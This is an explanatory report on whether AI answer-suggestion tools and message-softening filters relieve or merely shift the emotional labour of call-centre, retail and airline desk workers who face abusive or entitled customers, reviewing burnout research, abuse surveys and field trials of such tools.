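# Does AI assistance relieve or shift the emotional labour of front-office workers facing abusive or entitled customers?

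## What is emotional labour, and what do abusive customers do to workers?

Front-office workers, such as call-centre agents, hotel receptionists, airline desk staff and shop assistants, deal directly with customers in person, by phone or in writing. Employers expect them to stay pleasant whatever the customer does, and sociologists call the effort this takes emotional labour. This effort wears people down, especially when customers are rude or threatening, and many workers burn out or quit. Some AI systems now advise workers during these conversations, and others talk to customers. Research has only partly settled whether these systems reduce emotional labour or shift it elsewhere.

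Suppose a passenger whose suitcase never came off the belt goes to the airline's baggage desk late at night. She shouts at the clerk that he has ruined her holiday and asks whether anybody in the building can do their job. The clerk did not lose the suitcase. With eleven more people in the queue, he has to find the tag number, file the claim and explain the compensation rules, keeping a level voice and a sympathetic face. He may be angry or frightened, but he must not let it show.

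### Emotional labour and burnout

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983), and flight attendants have been the standard example ever since. *Service robots for affective labor* (Dobrosovestnova, Hannibal and Reinboth, 2021) describes it as managing one's emotions to meet the requirements of paid work, often to produce a feeling in somebody else. For example, a clerk stays calm partly so that a passenger will calm down. People also manage their feelings in private life, such as at family dinners, but no employer sets the rules there.

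Hochschild described two ways of doing emotional labour. In surface acting, the worker shows the required emotion without feeling it. In deep acting, he changes how he sees the situation until he does feel it, or something close to it. Szczygiel and Bazińska (2021), in *Emotional Intelligence Mitigates the Effects of Customer Incivility on Surface Acting*, describe how the psychologist Alicia Grandey later fitted both into a general theory of emotion regulation, in which they differ largely in timing. Deep acting happens before the emotion has fully formed, while surface acting happens once the worker is already angry and can only control how he expresses it.

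The kind of deep acting that matters most for front-office work is reappraisal, which means reinterpreting an event to change the feeling it causes, for example by thinking "she is angry at the delay, not at me." Das Swain, Zhong and colleagues (2025) based the AI assistant in *AI on My Shoulder* on reappraisal because front-office workers have little freedom to choose their customers. A clerk who manages to reappraise has less anger to hide, while one who only surface acts has to suppress his anger throughout the conversation. Szczygiel and Bazińska cite earlier research that attributes the strain of surface acting to that effort and to feeling fake.

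Burnout is the long-term effect that most worries researchers. *Job Burnout* (Maslach, Schaufeli and Leiter, 2001) defines it as a prolonged response to chronic emotional and interpersonal stress at work. Psychologists measure its three parts with the *Maslach Burnout Inventory*, a questionnaire by Maslach, Jackson and colleagues in which respondents rate how often each statement applies to them, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day).

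- Emotional exhaustion is the feeling that work has drained you. Sample item: "I feel emotionally drained from my work."
- Depersonalisation is detachment from customers, to the point of treating them as objects. Sample item: "I don't really care what happens to some recipients." (Recipients are the people the worker serves.)
- A reduced sense of accomplishment shows in low scores on items such as "I have accomplished many worthwhile things in this job."

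Christina Maslach and Susan E. Jackson hold the 1981 copyright in these items, and Mind Garden publishes them. A general version of the questionnaire, which covers customer service among other occupations, calls the second part cynicism and the third professional efficacy.

Many studies measure only exhaustion, because it is easier. Maslach, Jackson and colleagues object to this in their guidance on the questionnaire, because the three parts it measures do not always rise and fall together. They call people who are exhausted but still care about customers "overextended", and keep "burnout" for those who are exhausted and have stopped caring. In 2016 they also withdrew the old cut-off scores, which had divided the population into thirds and labelled the top third "high". Older claims that some percentage of a workforce "has burnout" therefore deserve suspicion.

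### Incivility, abuse and entitlement

A passenger at the desk might behave badly in several ways, some much easier for employers to act on than others.

Customer incivility is rude or demeaning treatment whose intent to harm is ambiguous, such as a passenger sighing, talking over the clerk and asking whether he is new. The examples Szczygiel and Bazińska list are ignoring employees, making disrespectful comments about them and blaming them for problems they did not cause. Customer abuse means open insults, threats, sexual harassment or violence, such as a passenger calling the clerk an idiot and saying she will wait for him in the car park. The two differ in intent. In *The impact of third-party aggression on Italian and Irish employees' well-being*, Sommovigo (2018) treats a clear intent to hurt somebody, physically or psychologically, as common to all workplace aggression, and incivility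 lacks this clear intent.

Entitlement is a customer's belief that she deserves more than the service includes. An entitled passenger can politely insist that the airline pay for a new wardrobe tonight and that a manager come down to apologise in person. Customers often become rude when the worker cannot meet such demands, and Das Swain and colleagues note that psychologists have named growing entitlement as one possible cause of incivility.

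Incivility is usually harder for a worker to prove than abuse, because the customer can always deny it ("I was just in a hurry"). Namin, Øgaard and Røislien (2021), in *Workplace Incivility and Turnover Intention in Organizations*, observe that a rude person can blame any harm on oversight, ignorance or personality. A clerk who reports a customer's sigh has to persuade his manager that it meant something, and may look thin-skinned for trying. Companies also find it difficult to react to rudeness because it is usually not illegal, according to *A Threat of Customer Incivility and Job Stress to Hotel Employee Retention*.

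Refusing to serve the customer is even harder. Szczygiel and Bazińska give several reasons why customers can be rude with little risk: the encounter is short, the customer is mostly anonymous and doesn't expect to meet the worker again, and the customer decides whether to buy. Afterwards the firm asks the customer, never the worker, whether the conversation was satisfactory. A colleague who behaved the same way would risk a formal reprimand.

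Workers often don't report plain hostility either. The Institute of Customer Service, a British professional body, found that only 44% of workers who had experienced hostility reported it. Of those who didn't, 52% thought reporting it would make no difference, and others said it happened too regularly. Complaint records therefore omit much of the problem, and an employer who judges an AI tool by the number of reported incidents will miss it too.

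### From the hostile call to the resignation letter

Researchers usually study incivility and abuse together as customer mistreatment. The harm begins during the conversation, and experiments show this most clearly. *When customers exhibit verbal aggression, employees pay cognitive costs* (Rafaeli, Erez and colleagues, 2012) reports four experiments. In the first, people remembered less of what customers had asked for when the customers were aggressive. In the second, employees of a mobile-phone company did worse on recognition memory and on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. The fourth tied aggression to poorer task performance, especially when the aggressive customer had high status.

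*Eliminating Service Errors from Hostile Customer Encounters* (2012), an account of the research from a co-author's university, the University of Maryland, describes students in Israel and England who handled simulated requests in tones from neutral to aggressive. Even a brief hostile encounter impaired their memory, and those who met several aggressive customers in a row did much worse. Shouting at the baggage clerk therefore makes him more likely to mistype the tag number, which gives the passenger more reason to shout. The simulations show that aggression causes the lapses, which is hard to show with surveys, but simulations with students can't establish how large the effect is in a clerk with ten years at the desk.

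In the third experiment, people who could take another person's perspective lost less of their cognitive performance. That fits the case for reappraisal as a remedy, though taking a customer's perspective while they are shouting is presumably much harder than taking someone's perspective in a laboratory.

Mistreatment by one customer may also affect how workers treat the next. *Investigating employees’ emotional and cognitive reactions to customer mistreatment* (2020) presented 157 participants in Italy and 259 in Ireland with scenarios involving incivility, verbal aggression or no mistreatment. Both mistreatment groups reported more negative emotion, more cognitive impairment and a stronger intention to be uncivil to customers in general than the control group did. The study did not measure how participants actually treated customers. Still, one bad customer was enough to affect their attitude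 to customers in general, which looks like a mild form of depersonalisation.

Researchers use daily-diary studies to examine what happens after the call ends. The same people answer short surveys day after day, so researchers can compare each worker's bad days with their good ones. Safety+Health's *Many customer service workers turn to 'retail therapy' to cope* describes a Michigan State University study that surveyed 94 call-centre workers at a Chinese bank several times a day for 15 consecutive workdays. Workers' moods soured after customers yelled or argued, and those who suffered verbal abuse were more likely to go on stress-related shopping sprees.

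The effects of mistreatment can last into the next day. In a doctoral thesis, *Customer Mistreatment and its Effect on Service Employees’ Well-being*, Wu (2023) found that emotional exhaustion on the evening after mistreatment carried over into negative emotions the next morning and further exhaustion the next evening. Poor sleep may be part of the reason. Dolan (2019), in *Customer mistreatment can harm your sleep quality according to new psychology research*, reports a study of call-centre workers in which mistreatment was associated with poorer sleep and poorer recovery in the morning. Brooding probably contributes too. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2018) summarises research on 737 call-centre employees in China indicating that repeatedly going over the episode prolongs the pain, even though people often believe it gives them insight.

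Wu's data suggest that each bad evening makes the next one worse. This counts against adaptation theory, described by Namin and colleagues, which holds that people get used to a recurring annoyance and return to their earlier level of well-being. Such adaptation may still happen over months or years.

Evidence on the long run comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011), the most informative on surface acting, combined 494 correlations from 95 independent studies. Surface acting and the mismatch between felt and required emotion that prompts it correlated with impaired well-being at between .39 and .48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring those figures gives the share of the differences between workers that each measure has in common with impaired well-being,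 about 15 to 23 per cent, which is substantial for a single feature of a job. The correlations with job attitudes such as satisfaction ran from −.24 to −.40.

Deep acting had only weak links with impaired well-being, and it correlated positively with how well workers performed the emotional side of the job (.18) and with customer satisfaction (.37). These results are compatible with *Emotional labor and employee outcomes* (Humphrey, 2023), which concluded from 175 studies that emotional labour can harm or benefit workers, depending on which kind of acting they do. An AI tool that helped workers see the customer differently might therefore do some good, while one that only helped them produce a more convincing smile might do none. This is still a hypothesis, since a correlation between deep acting and well-being could also mean that people who feel well find deep acting easier.

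The meta-analysis *Customer Service Stress* (Arvan, Dreibelbis and Spector, 2019) pooled 72 studies with 20,701 participants. Customer mistreatment was associated with emotional exhaustion, lower job satisfaction, poorer service and intention to quit. The pattern resembled that for mistreatment in general, so rudeness from customers seems to do about as much damage as rudeness from inside the firm. *A meta-analysis of the impact of customer mistreatment on service employees* (Wu, Groth and colleagues, 2023) covered 135 samples and 47,964 people. Negative emotions partly explained the link between mistreatment and both surface acting and the intention to leave. A smaller meta-analysis of 80 samples in Wu's thesis found effects ranging from moderately small to moderately large.

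Namin and colleagues put the overall effect of incivility on the intention to leave at 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.33. Only three of their 46 studies concerned customer incivility, and most of the rest were about co-workers. The estimate is therefore limited evidence about the effect of customers, and it doesn't show how many workers actually left.

The link between customer rudeness and exhaustion may partly reflect workers' temperament, since gloomy people may both notice more rudeness and report more exhaustion. Szczygiel and Bazińska checked for this in a survey of 315 retail employees. After they controlled for each person's general tendency towards good or bad moods, customer incivility was still associated with exhaustion, and surface acting still accounted for part of the link. In a second sample, of 292 customer service representatives, the link was weaker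 among people who rated themselves as good at handling emotions.

A second worry is that employees' behaviour sometimes causes the mistreatment. Spector, who co-wrote the 72-study meta-analysis, says in a summary of it, *Mistreatment by Customers*, that a negative encounter often began with the employee. Arvan, Shimon and colleagues, in *Examining temporal precedence between customer mistreatment and customer-directed counterproductive work behavior*, surveyed call-centre employees twice. Harmful acts towards customers predicted later mistreatment by customers, but mistreatment did not predict later harmful acts. This fits poorly with the popular story that rude customers provoke staff into revenge, which University of Mississippi's *Is the Customer Always Right?* (2026) repeats, along with the more plausible observation that staff "check out" and quit. It largely doesn't affect the evidence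 on exhaustion and memory. However, a worn-out worker who is short with customers may well attract more hostility, and if so, reducing exhaustion could reduce abuse too.

### How common abuse is

The best official figures come from Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions. In its 2021 survey, people who deal with customers were twice as likely as other workers to experience adverse social behaviour, which covers bullying, harassment, violence, verbal abuse or threats, and unwanted sexual attention. Close to 13% of all EU workers had experienced such behaviour, Euronews (2023) reported, and women aged 18 to 34 were nearly four times as likely as men of the same age to face unwanted sexual attention. Eurofound's *Trends in job quality*, based on a 2024 survey, also links frequent contact with the public to a higher risk, particularly of verbal abuse, threats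 and physical violence.

British figures are higher. In a recent wave of its tracker survey, the Institute of Customer Service found that 42% of frontline workers had experienced hostility from customers in the previous six months, up from 36% in an earlier wave. Among those who had faced verbal hostility, 22% had also been threatened with physical violence. Of the workers who experienced abuse, 26% took time off because of it, for an average of seven days.

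Abuse seems even worse in shops. The Retail Trust, a charity for retail workers, surveyed 1,669 of them between September 2025 and February 2026. *Customer abuse in retail*, a summary by the law firm Foot Anstey, reports that they experienced verbal or physical abuse on 15% of working days, or about three days a month for a full-time worker. Earlier Retail Trust research, cited in Alliance Manchester Business School's *New guidance helps retailers prevent and manage violence against staff*, found that 77% had experienced abuse within a year and 43% were considering leaving the sector.

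These numbers are a poor basis for ranking countries or trades, because the surveys cover different periods and define the behaviour differently. Both British organisations campaign against abuse, which may affect who answers, and Eurofound's 13% also includes bullying by colleagues and managers. All the surveys probably undercount incivility, because few people remember minor rudeness months later.

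### Relief or shift

An AI tool can make a worker's next conversation easier and still leave the workforce no better off. Relief means that the emotional burden on workers falls, without an offsetting rise elsewhere in their own work or in other people's. A shift means a change in who carries the burden, when they carry it, or what form it takes, without an equal fall in the total.

Suppose a tool at a baggage desk finds a passenger's suitcase in ten seconds and she stops shouting. The tool has relieved the clerk's burden, because nobody else has to absorb her anger. If the tool instead passes her to a supervisor, the clerk feels better but the supervisor feels worse, so the burden has shifted to another person. The burden can also shift in time, if the tool's encouragement gets the clerk through the night but he lies awake afterwards, or in form, if he no longer has to find kind words himself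 but must check the tool's words or apologise for them.

The least obvious way AI can shift emotional labour is by concentrating hard cases on fewer workers. Suppose 10 of every 100 calls are hostile, so a worker who takes 50 calls a day gets 5 hostile ones. If an AI system resolves half of the ordinary calls and none of the hostile ones, 55 calls reach people, and 10 of those are hostile. If the employer then cuts staff so that each remaining worker still takes 50 calls a day, each gets about 9 hostile ones. The total number of hostile calls is the same, but fewer people take them, with fewer pleasant conversations in between. The experiments with several aggressive customers in a row suggest that this matters.

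The test also determines which evidence counts. The diary studies give reason to look at how workers feel that evening and the next day, as well as straight after a call. A fall in exhaustion is not enough if depersonalisation rises, as it might if workers came to treat customers as text to process. The strongest evidence would track exhaustion, depersonalisation and actual resignations over months, and would include the colleagues and supervisors who never use the tool.

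Employers and researchers have used AI in these conversations in five main ways. Answer-suggestion tools propose replies that the worker can use, edit or ignore. Other software softens a customer's words or voice before they reach the worker. Some assistants offer the worker calming messages. Service bots talk to the customer before any person does, and sentiment analysis rates words or speech as positive or negative.

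## Do AI answer suggestions make customers politer and keep workers in the job?

Most research on answer-suggestion tools concerns typed chat. Suppose the passenger with the missing suitcase gives up on the queue, goes home and opens the airline's chat window. She types that two people have lied to her already and that she wants her bag NOW. The clerk's screen shows him a draft reply: "I'm so sorry, that's the last thing you need after a long flight. Could you send me the tag number so I can trace the bag?" Below it is a link to the airline's rules on delayed luggage. He can send the draft with one click, rewrite it or type his own reply.

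The drafts come from a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, describe how an AI company adapted one for customer service. The company took an early model from OpenAI's GPT family and trained it on past chats, labelled with how long each took and whether the worker solved the problem. It also flagged the best performers' chats, because much of what they do well, such as calming a tense customer, is hard to write down as a rule. Further training encouraged the model to express empathy and avoid unprofessional language. One of its suggestions was "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". The tool offered no suggestion when the model had too little training data for a situation.

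Such a tool could reduce emotional labour by saving the clerk the effort of finding kind words for somebody who is insulting him, or by calming the passenger, so that the clerk has less anger to hide. Researchers know much more about how it affects the passenger, because chat logs record her messages but not the clerk's feelings.

### A staggered rollout at a software company

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2025 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* covers 3 million chats by 5,172 workers who answered technical questions for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. About 89% of the workers were outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. Customers regularly swore at the workers, abused them or "yelled" by typing in capitals.

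The company introduced the tool one worker at a time, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online session. Only two people at the AI company could run these sessions, and the budget for licences was limited. The share of active workers with the tool in an average team rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021. The researchers observed 1,636 workers using it.

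Because access came at different times, they could compare each worker's results before and after, and set the change against the change among colleagues who were still without the tool. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. The equation is:

y_it = α_i + δ_t + βAI_it + γX_it + ε_it

The outcome y_it might be the average tone of worker i's customers in month t. α_i accounts for anything constant about that worker, such as a soothing style, and δ_t accounts for anything that affected everybody that month, such as tax season. X_it adjusts for time in the job, and ε_it is leftover variation. AI_it is 1 once the worker has the tool and 0 before, so β is the estimated effect of having it.

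Suppose the tone of Ana's customers averages 0.10 in September and 0.32 in November, after she gets the tool. Ben is still waiting for his training session, and the tone of his customers goes from 0.12 to 0.16 over the same months. Ana's customers improve by 0.22 and Ben's by 0.04, so the estimated effect is the difference, 0.18.

The method works only if, without the tool, Ana's customers would have changed as much as Ben's. That might not hold if managers, who chose when each worker trained, put their most promising people first. Employees of the AI company told the researchers that managers mainly wanted to avoid taking a whole team off work at once. Productivity gains were at least as large when the researchers instead used the date a worker's team began using the tool, which depends less on the individual. A small randomised pilot in August 2020, in which they could identify 22 workers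 with the tool, showed similar productivity gains.

The researchers scored tone with SiEBERT, a language model that others had adapted for sentiment analysis using data such as product reviews and tweets. It rates text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They scored the customer's and the worker's messages separately in each chat, then averaged the scores for each worker in each month.

### Kinder messages, fewer manager requests, fewer resignations

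Customers' messages became more positive as soon as a worker got the tool, and stayed so. Their average positivity score rose by 0.18 points from about 0.14. That rise is half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the monthly averages normally vary. Workers at every level of skill and experience benefited, especially those in the lower to lower-middle range.

Customers also asked for a manager less often. Before the tool they did so in about 6% of chats, and the share fell by almost 25%. Such requests usually mean that a customer is frustrated and doubts that the worker can help, so they are unpleasant to receive even when the worker passes them on. The fall also helps show whether the tool relieves emotional labour or shifts it, because a supervisor would otherwise have to deal with the angry customer. However, the researchers had data only on requests, not on how many of these customers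 reached a supervisor.

At a desk where each worker takes 40 chats a day, manager requests would fall by 25%, from 2.4 a day (6% of chats) to 1.8. The fall at the software company was smaller because workers also went from 2.4 chats an hour to about 15% more with the tool, partly by handling more at once. Over eight hours of chatting, manager requests would fall by about 14%, from 1.15 in roughly 19 chats to 1.0 in 22. Workers may be just as tired at the end of a shift if they deal with more customers, even if they find each one easier.

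Among workers with less than six months in the job, attrition was about 10 percentage points lower with the tool, against a baseline of 25%. This is a large effect in an industry with high turnover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year.

The result on resignations is also the least secure, as the researchers warn. A worker can leave only once, so they couldn't compare the same person's resignations before and after getting the tool, and had to drop α_i, the term for each individual worker. Instead they compared workers who had the tool with workers of equal tenure who didn't. If managers tended to give licences to people they expected to stay, workers with the tool would have resigned less even if it had no effect.

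New workers may have stayed because they were meeting their targets and earning more, rather than because customers were nicer to them. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical worker's take-home pay, and these usually depended on chats per hour and the share of problems solved. The tool raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15 per cent on average and by about 30 per cent among the least experienced and least skilled. Managers believed that some workers earned more as a result, at least until employers raise the targets. Higher pay is a good reason to stay, but it doesn't reduce emotional labour as nicer customers would.

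### Does a kinder chat mean less emotional labour?

"Generative AI at Work" describes customers as more polite, which goes a little further than its sentiment score can support. The score doesn't separate anger at the worker from anger at the product. "This software has ruined my payroll" is negative but insults nobody. The average score can also rise because contented customers thank workers more warmly, while the few who swear go on swearing. Abusive messages probably matter more for burnout than the average message does, and the half standard deviation rise in average sentiment is consistent with either a large fall in abuse or none at all.

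Customers' opinions after the chat didn't improve either. The company surveyed a random sample of customers and subtracted the percentage who would not recommend the worker from the percentage who would. This score averaged 80% and barely changed. Perhaps the tool made the conversation more pleasant without changing what customers thought of the service afterwards. A more pleasant conversation might still help the worker, who has to sit through it.

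The workers' own messages scored 0.89 out of a possible 1 before the tool arrived and rose only 0.02 points with it. The company had trained them to be extremely polite, so there was little room for improvement. It is hard to tell from these scores whether being polite became less tiring. A worker who sends a cheerful sentence written by the tool may be spared the effort of composing it, or may be just as furious as before, and the chat would get the same score either way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure how workers felt, and they treat turnover as a broad proxy for it.

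The better argument that AI suggestions relieve emotional labour is that they calm the customer, which leaves the worker with less anger to suppress. On this view, the suggested words help even if the worker doesn't mean them.

Some of the benefit may also come from better English. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used another language model to rate the workers' writing and found that it became clearer and closer to native American English, especially in the Philippines. They point out that workers abroad can face cultural barriers or judgements from customers. A tool that removes small oddities of phrasing might spare them some contempt, although the study did not test whether this explains the change in customers' tone. If it does, the result would apply less well where workers and customers already share a first language.

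Workers also seem to have learned from the tool. During software outages, when it made no suggestions, those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before it arrived. The gain appeared among workers who had followed its advice closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored it. This evidence is about speed, and nobody has shown that workers also learn to handle hostile customers better and keep that skill when the tool is off.

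All of this evidence comes from one firm, which had fairly stable products and used a GPT model that predates ChatGPT. Current models write much better, which might strengthen the effect on customers.

### What workers reported at the end of the day

A trial at an American meal-delivery company provides some of the missing evidence on feelings. In 2021 the company gave its chat workers an answer-suggestion tool, each on a randomly assigned date between 18 January and 29 September. This is a stronger design than the software company's, because managers had no say in who went first. The tool's maker grew out of Crisis Text Line, a charity that supports people in distress by text message, and its suggestions followed a simple pattern of offering help, apologising, acknowledging the feeling and giving thanks.

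In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas asked workers to rate their mood at the end of each workday on a seven-point scale from "very unhappy" to "very happy". Across all kinds of work combined, workers with access to the AI tool reported lower moods than workers without it. But those who worked only in chat felt better after they got the tool, and the newest gained the most. Without it, the average worker needed more than a year's experience to feel as happy as a new recruit who had it.

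The company had not introduced the tool for email or telephone, however, and workers who switched between chat and those channels felt worse after they got it, with the drop occurring on the days they spent away from chat. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that expectations changed, so that once people had worked with help, the same work without it felt worse than before. Their interviews with the workers supported this. This is a shift in time, because the tool improves work on chat days but worsens it on days spent on other channels. The company had randomised only the dates, not who worked in which channel, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the contrast.

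Workers with access to the tool were more likely to report a neutral or positive mood than a negative one, but among those in a good mood, fewer were "very happy". In interviews, workers said they found it rewarding to solve a customer's problem. Zhang and Narayandas suspect that this reward shrinks when the job becomes clicking on suggestions, because it is no longer obvious who helped the customer. A single question about mood doesn't measure burnout, but the finding resembles one of burnout's three parts, a reduced sense of accomplishment. A tool could plausibly reduce both workers' exhaustion and their pride in their work.

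### What the suggestions can't fix

The same trial produced better evidence on customers. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, reports that the trial covered 138 workers and over 250,000 conversations, and that workers with the tool replied 22% faster. Their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions, with the largest gain in empathy.

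The *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, which accompany Zhang and Narayandas's article in *Management Science*, compare each customer's last message with the first to account for the customer's initial mood. The tool raised the final sentiment score by about 0.45 points, on a scale with a maximum of 2, and by 0.28 in the most cautious check. The gain was larger in chats that began badly. Since unhappy customers have more room to improve, Zhang and Narayandas repeated the analysis without the chats that started out most positive, and the pattern remained. The tool therefore helped most where workers most needed help, although a gloomy first message is much less serious than a threat.

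Much of the effect seems to come from what the workers wrote. Among chats where the researchers knew why the customer had written, the estimated effect for the reference category of customers was 0.32 points. It dropped to 0.11 once they accounted for how much empathy, information and problem-solving the worker's messages contained. Message content was not randomised, so this is weaker evidence than the overall effect, but it fits the idea that well-chosen words calm people down.

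Customers who came back with the same complaint were harder to please, and their sentiment barely improved even though workers with the tool answered them much faster and gave them more information. In one case, a customer kept receiving the wrong meals because the company had opened a new fulfilment centre. The tool could find the cause and the worker could offer credit, but neither could fix the problem at the centre. The customer replied that this was "not a solution". Such customers have good reason to be angry, and the worker can offer them little more than a well-worded apology.

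A much larger trial found effects in the same direction. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 workers with less than a year's experience on Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave about half of them a tool that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and the share of dissatisfied ratings fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%. These gains are small, but many workers rarely used the tool. On an average day, workers with access used a suggestion in 29% of chats, and about 18% of these workers never used one.

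The tool did not change how often customers returned with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues explain that Alibaba's rules on what a worker may do for a customer stayed the same throughout. An AI tool can phrase a refusal politely, but it doesn't give the worker authority to grant a refund. This limits the relief any answer-suggestion tool can bring, because many customers come back, and some will be angrier, often with a different worker.

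Ni and colleagues also found that the tool's effect depended on workers' previous ratings. In the lowest-rated fifth of workers, access to the tool raised ratings by 0.81 points and cut the share of dissatisfied ratings by 21.5 percentage points. In the highest-rated fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and the share of dissatisfied ratings rose by 7 percentage points. These top workers seem to have used the time they saved to attend to other chats, which left their original customers waiting for replies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had also found small declines in customer satisfaction among the most skilled workers.

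The Alibaba trial measured low ratings rather than insults, but it suggests that a tool can reduce friction for struggling workers while slightly increasing it for their best colleagues. The average hides this difference. The improvement is large enough to matter for the weakest workers, since they presumably receive the most complaints to begin with.

### New tasks at a power company

Interviews can reveal effects that trials were not designed to measure. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent a week at a Chinese power company's call centre and interviewed 13 workers. Unlike the assistants in the trials, the workers' AI assistant mainly transcribes calls, fills in forms and labels the caller's emotion, so the interviews are better evidence about AI assistance in general than about suggested replies.

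The workers were mostly positive. The transcript saved them from memorising addresses and meter numbers, and one worker whose headset failed mid-call could read what the customer was saying and carry on. But the assistant also created work, which Qin and colleagues sort into three burdens.

The learning burden was the effort of adapting to the assistant's weaknesses. It had trouble with Cantonese and strong accents, and it split phone numbers into fragments that workers had to piece together. The compliance burden came from the company's standards. The assistant wrote long descriptions in everyday language, but the company wanted short ones in its official terms, so workers had to cut and reword them. One worker said typing the whole thing might have been faster. The psychological burden was the frustration of dealing with surplus or wrong text under pressure.

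One worker said that when a caller was upset and the call ran past half an hour, the assistant might transcribe only the first 10 or 15 minutes and then freeze. If that is typical, the help stops when workers are least able to take notes themselves, such as during calls with abusive customers. This is one worker's account of one system, and better software could fix the fault.

Qin and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the psychological burden rose or fell overall. Thirteen interviews at one site couldn't settle that, and the lead author works for the power company, which may have made the workers more careful in what they said. The interviews do establish that some of the saved effort returns as checking. The burden changes form, since workers have less to remember but more to correct. Correcting a form is dull, but it may well be less draining than being shouted at, so workers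 could still be better off. Much depends on whether they have to make the corrections while the customer is still on the line.

### Proving that you are human

Suggested replies also affect how a worker comes across. Cheshin, Glikson and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Emotional Labor*, observed service centres and interviewed workers and managers to learn how emotional labour changes when service moves from speech to text. Some of it becomes easier because workers feel emotions less intensely, customers can't hear distress in their voices, and they can revise replies before sending them or paste in prewritten messages.

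The drawback is that the results often read as though a machine had produced them. Cheshin and colleagues call this robotic acting: workers express emotion through a largely cognitive routine, which has less effect on customers. Workers then have to convince the customer that a person is there, a task that hardly exists at a desk or on the telephone. The researchers call this second form of labour rehumanisation. They suggest that the classic distinction between surface and deep acting may not fully apply to text.

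These findings concern text-based service and prewritten messages in general, and Cheshin and colleagues did not set out to test AI suggestions. The same problem would arise with stock phrases written without AI. AI might ease it, since a model can mention the customer's suitcase instead of apologising for "any inconvenience". But AI might also make the problem worse by giving every worker the same polished voice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence of this. With the tool, the textual similarity between the messages of high-skilled and low-skilled workers rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning.

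In the meal-delivery trial, AI suggestions caused this kind of trouble directly. Some customers had already dealt with a chatbot that failed to understand them. When a worker using the tool then answered very quickly, they suspected they were still talking to a machine, and slower replies improved their mood, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The workers may have sensed this, because they used slightly fewer suggestions after a chatbot had failed. Zhang and Narayandas couldn't tell whether the workers did so to sound more human or because they had lost faith in the software.

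Workers used slightly more suggestions as the day went on, an increase of about two percentage points after 40 conversations. The researchers think this may be a sign of fatigue. If so, workers rely more on ready-made words when they have less energy to make them sound like their own.

The Alibaba trial comes closest to separating the effect of AI from that of prewritten text. Workers with and without the AI tool could all search a library of standard replies, so the gain of 0.042 rating points is roughly what AI suggestions added to those replies. That gain is far smaller than the enthusiasm for these tools would suggest, although the trial lasted only four weeks and most chats went ahead without a suggestion. The trial did not record how often customers asked whether they were talking to a person, which would have shown whether AI suggestions make rehumanisation easier or harder.

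## Can software soften abuse before the worker hears or reads it?

Unlike answer-suggestion tools, which change what the worker sends, filters change what he receives. Software can rewrite a passenger's typed insults before the clerk reads them, or soften her voice before it reaches his headset. The case for filtering is that it removes the clerk's exposure to the abuse instead of leaving him to cope with it.

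### How ProxyLLM rewrites a message

Jo and Seo (2025), in *ProxyLLM*, describe an add-on for the Chrome web browser that sits between the customer's message and the worker. It works in four steps:

1. When a message opens on the worker's screen, the add-on hides the text and shows a waiting notice.
2. It sends the text to a server, where a simple sentiment-analysis program scores it from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).
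3. If the score is below zero, a language model rewrites the message. The basic instruction is to make it "more polite", but the worker can choose a neutral or positive tone, write an instruction of his own, or keep the original.
4. The add-on puts the new version where the old one was.

Suppose the passenger writes: "THIRD time I'm asking. Are you stupid or just lazy? My insulin is in that bag and I fly home Thursday. Find it or I'll come down there and find YOU." A polite version might read: "This is my third message. My insulin is in the missing bag and I fly home on Thursday. Please could you find it before then?" The clerk still learns what the passenger needs, why it is urgent and that the airline has already failed her twice. The polite version removes the insult, but it also removes her threat to come and find him.

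Jo and Seo tested ProxyLLM on only ten negative messages, which they wrote by hand. They had ProxyLLM make the messages positive, then used three commercial language models to score both versions. The models' average scores ranged from −0.66 to −0.48 for the originals and from 0.18 to 0.28 for the rewrites. No customer service worker took part, and nobody checked whether the rewrites kept the customer's meaning. The test therefore provides no evidence about stress, burnout or resignations. The demonstration version works only in Gmail.

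A positive score is also a doubtful measure of success. A passenger without her insulin is unhappy, so a faithful version of her message should probably still score below zero. This test can't distinguish a complaint with the insults removed from one that now sounds like a compliment.

The program that decides which messages need rewriting also seems to score polite wording too highly. It gave the rewritten messages an average of 0.83, far above the language models' scores. It might therefore leave a threat such as "I do hope you get home safely tonight" unchanged.

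Other research on rewriting suggests that changing a message's tone is easier than preserving the grievance. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) found that rewriting harmful social media comments often moved their emotion towards neutral or positive. In an example from *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025), Apple's "friendly" setting turned "I've been cheated!" into "I'm feeling a bit disappointed and let down." The rewrite lost the accusation of fraud, which a clerk would handle quite differently from mild disappointment.

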